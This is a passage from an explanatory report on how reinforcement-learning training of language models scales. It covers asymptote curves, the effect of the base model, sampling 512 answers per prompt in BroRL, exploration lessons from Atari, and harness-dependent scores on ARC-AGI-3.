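Some of the 254 unsolved problems may also need only more samples. After 256 failures, a model's chance of solving a problem could still be as high as about 1%, and ordinary training with groups of 16 answers would find such a solution within a few visits to the problem. Problems are harder when the chance is one in a million or less. As Foster and colleagues proved for their simplified setting, better exploration can't avoid generating the million or more answers this would typically take unless the learner can build the solution in steps.

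### Where training curves flatten

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the returns change as training compute grows. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Most of their runs trained an 8B model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, and they fitted the results with the curve

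R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the asymptote, the level at which the curve flattens. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times.

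A method that only speeds up training therefore adds little to a long run. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has an asymptote of 60%. When training reaches four times C_mid, the model scores 57.6%. Doubling the training speed would raise that score to 59.4%, while raising the asymptote to 70% would bring it to 67.1%.

Khatri and colleagues tested which choices affect the asymptote and which affect only the speed.

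| Change | Asymptote | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer loss functions (CISPO, GSPO) in place of DAPO's | much higher | CISPO somewhat faster |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 | no clear gain |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| More prompts per batch | higher | slower at first |
| Larger model | much higher | passes the 8B model with a sixth of the compute |
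| Generating answers continuously during updates | similar | much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | similar | similar |
| 8 to 32 answers per prompt, same total batch | unchanged | unchanged |

The loss functions differ mainly in how they limit each update. The 32-bit arithmetic corrects a distortion in the updates, which arises because the program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

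Some of these effects shrank when the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. When they undid one choice at a time, most versions still reached about the same asymptote. For comparison, three identical runs gave asymptotes within about 0.02 of each other. Even reverting to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training. The choices evidently overlap, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains.

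Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The later scores stayed close to the curve's prediction.

Several of the changes in the table raised the asymptote, though none is a novelty bonus or a reset. A plateau may therefore come from a short answer limit or imprecise arithmetic, rather than from the model having exhausted its base model's coverage. The curves also track average success, so an asymptote of 0.61 could describe a model that solves 61% of problems every time or one that solves every problem 61% of the time. Only the first would need to find new solutions to improve, because the second could improve by becoming more reliable.

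### How the base model changes the curve

Each curve from Khatri and colleagues describes one model and one set of training problems. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the pretraining. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained several of them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move in its solution was right.

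The results fit a rule with two parts:

success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next move in human games, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute. A lower loss gave a higher success rate at C_ref. More pretraining data also gave a steeper slope, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute brought a larger gain. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1B language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

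A better base model can let reinforcement learning keep improving with more compute for longer, even if exploration doesn't change. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%.

These gains were in pass@1. For the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining often raised it more. On hard puzzles, training moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. A move with a probability just under 5% is still easy to find, since it would appear in more than half of all groups of 16 attempts. The models also learned to consider more alternatives at each move but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations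 longer than five moves.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports better pass@16 results for a much larger model. Both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of training steps, and accuracy also improved on held-out tasks. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety. But in the open-model tests, base models often overtook trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so pass@16 results can't rule out a loss of coverage.

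Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two shapes that researchers now use to predict returns, the flattening curve from Khatri and colleagues and a straight line in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14B model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two shapes were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code problems flattened. Early results can therefore fit two very different forecasts of how long the gains will last.

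Cheng and colleagues also found that ordinary GRPO can widen coverage. After training on mathematics, the 14B model's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved, but fell on AIME 2024. They explain that training on one task can make a rare strategy more common on another. If a model's chance of solving a puzzle rises from one in 5,000 to one in 500, its pass@1024 rises from 19% to 87%, although the strategy is not new.

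The model answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Even so, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the model discovered new approaches, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

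### Room to increase compute

How much further reinforcement learning can scale also depends on how much more compute developers can afford. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for that training, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

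While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can multiply it by ten without greatly increasing the total. Starting from a share of 3.75%, the developer can do this only about once. After a 27-fold increase, reinforcement learning would use as much of the budget as pretraining, and from then on it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Developers may have already passed this point, since the figure for R1-Zero is from early 2025.

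A more efficient exploration method would then have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If it found the same solutions with half as many samples, the benefit would equal that of doubling the compute budget, or about a third of the benefit of a tenfold increase. A method that found solutions ordinary training would need too much compute to reach could instead raise the asymptote, and it would become more valuable as ordinary training slowed down. The scaling laws from Khatri, Shen and Cheng and their colleagues have no separate term for exploration, so they can't be used to predict the size of either effect.

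### BroRL and 512 answers per prompt

The simplest way to explore more is to sample more answers to each problem. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 1.5B ProRL model after it had stopped improving at 3,000 training steps. They continued training one copy with the usual 16 answers per prompt and another with 512. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Answers per prompt | Extra steps | Answers sampled | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
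|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 answers per prompt, the model kept improving on all three sets of tasks, while the other copy improved only on code after the first 225 steps. It also sampled answers about twice as fast, because a graphics processor works more efficiently on many answers to the same prompt. Of the sampled answers, 62% were useful for training, compared with 41% for the other copy, because fewer groups were all correct or all wrong.

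The gains are small, however. After about 140 hours of training for each copy, the average difference in pass@1 over more than 10,000 results was 0.33 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but some benchmarks showed no consistent gain with either method. The researchers suggest that even 512 answers may be too few for some of the harder problems.

The experiment also changed the batch size and learning rate. Each batch kept 128 prompts with 512 answers each, compared with 512 prompts with 16 answers each, so it was eight times as large, and the researchers raised the learning rate to match. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the asymptote, but that splitting the same batch differently between prompts and answers made no difference from 8 to 32 answers per prompt. Some of BroRL's advantage may therefore come from its larger batches. Liu, Lu and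 colleagues tested no values between 16 and 512, so the best number of answers per prompt is unknown.

They explain the advantage by the effect of an update on answers that the model did not sample. When the sampled answers earn a positive reward overall, the update lowers the scores of all the others, including correct ones. In their analysis of a single update, a correct answer with probability p contributes to this effect in proportion to

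p² × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of samples. Raising N from 16 to 512 reduces the contribution by over 99% for an answer with a probability of 1%, by 39% for one in a thousand, and by only 0.05% for one in a million. Larger groups can therefore protect moderately rare solutions but do almost nothing for the rarest ones. This fits the experiment, in which a stalled model improved slightly but some benchmarks did not move.

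### What the game record predicts

Exploration methods brought large gains on a few Atari games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but novelty bonuses gave no overall benefit in the 60-game benchmark by Taïga and colleagues. If language models follow this pattern, better exploration will barely change the average over many problems but will help a lot on some that training would otherwise never solve. An average such as BroRL's 0.33 points could include such gains.

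The largest gains in games also relied on conditions that hold only partly for language models.

| Condition | Mathematics | Code | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attempts | no, often thousands of tokens | no, and tests also take time | no, many model calls and tool runs |
| Exact resets | yes, by reusing a prefix | yes, for the program text | partly, by rerunning saved commands |
| Credit for partial progress | rarely, though proof checkers can confirm lemmas | often, from the share of tests passed | sometimes, from milestones |
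| A simple test for new states | no | partly, from the program's behaviour | partly, from pages, files or rooms |

The main difference from games is the compute each action takes. Generating a token with a large model takes far more compute than moving a joystick in a game, so language-model training can't rely on rare luck as much as the game agents did.

Code is most like the games where Go-Explore worked, because a program can save versions that pass more tests and build on them. Mathematics with an ordinary answer checker is the least similar, because the learner seldom knows which line of an argument is worth returning to. Long agent tasks could benefit most from resets. If an attempt takes 100 steps and the difficult part begins at step 80, starting there reduces the number of steps by 80%. But the agent must be able to restore the environment to its earlier state, which is possible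 on a test computer and often impossible on a live website.

### New proofs and unfamiliar games in 2026

AI systems now find solutions that nobody had written down before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

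A system that produces a new proof has done more than repeat its training data, but the proof can come about in several ways. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a better way to search for proofs, or a stronger base model may have made the proof more likely from the start. The system may also have made many attempts and kept the one that passed a check, which can work even if training did nothing to make a correct proof more likely.

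ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration more directly. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to learn both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the best models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and kept track of the game in its own shorthand.

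The agents that found the keys in Montezuma's Revenge explored during training, over millions of steps or more, while GPT-6 Astra explored within a single game without any change to its weights. A model that explores this well could also produce more useful attempts during training, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

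| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points with the same weights, and the test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old context roughly tripled the score. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but it was testing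 its own product.

Retained memory may help for much the same reason that Go-Explore's archive did, since a system that forgets what it has tried has to explore it again. But memory can't account for all of the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, so the newer model itself was probably better. The rise from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September is harder to interpret, because the harness may have changed along with the model.

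A strong method at inference time can also make up for a smaller model. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small open-source model that wrote and ran Python code to solve each game. The team also won the final competition, with a score of 72.56% under strict compute limits.

These comparisons separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, but they do not show how much of the model's performance comes from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. To measure that, OpenAI would need to run a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning in the same harness, with the same number of attempts. The proofs would need a similar test, with the same search budget for both checkpoints.
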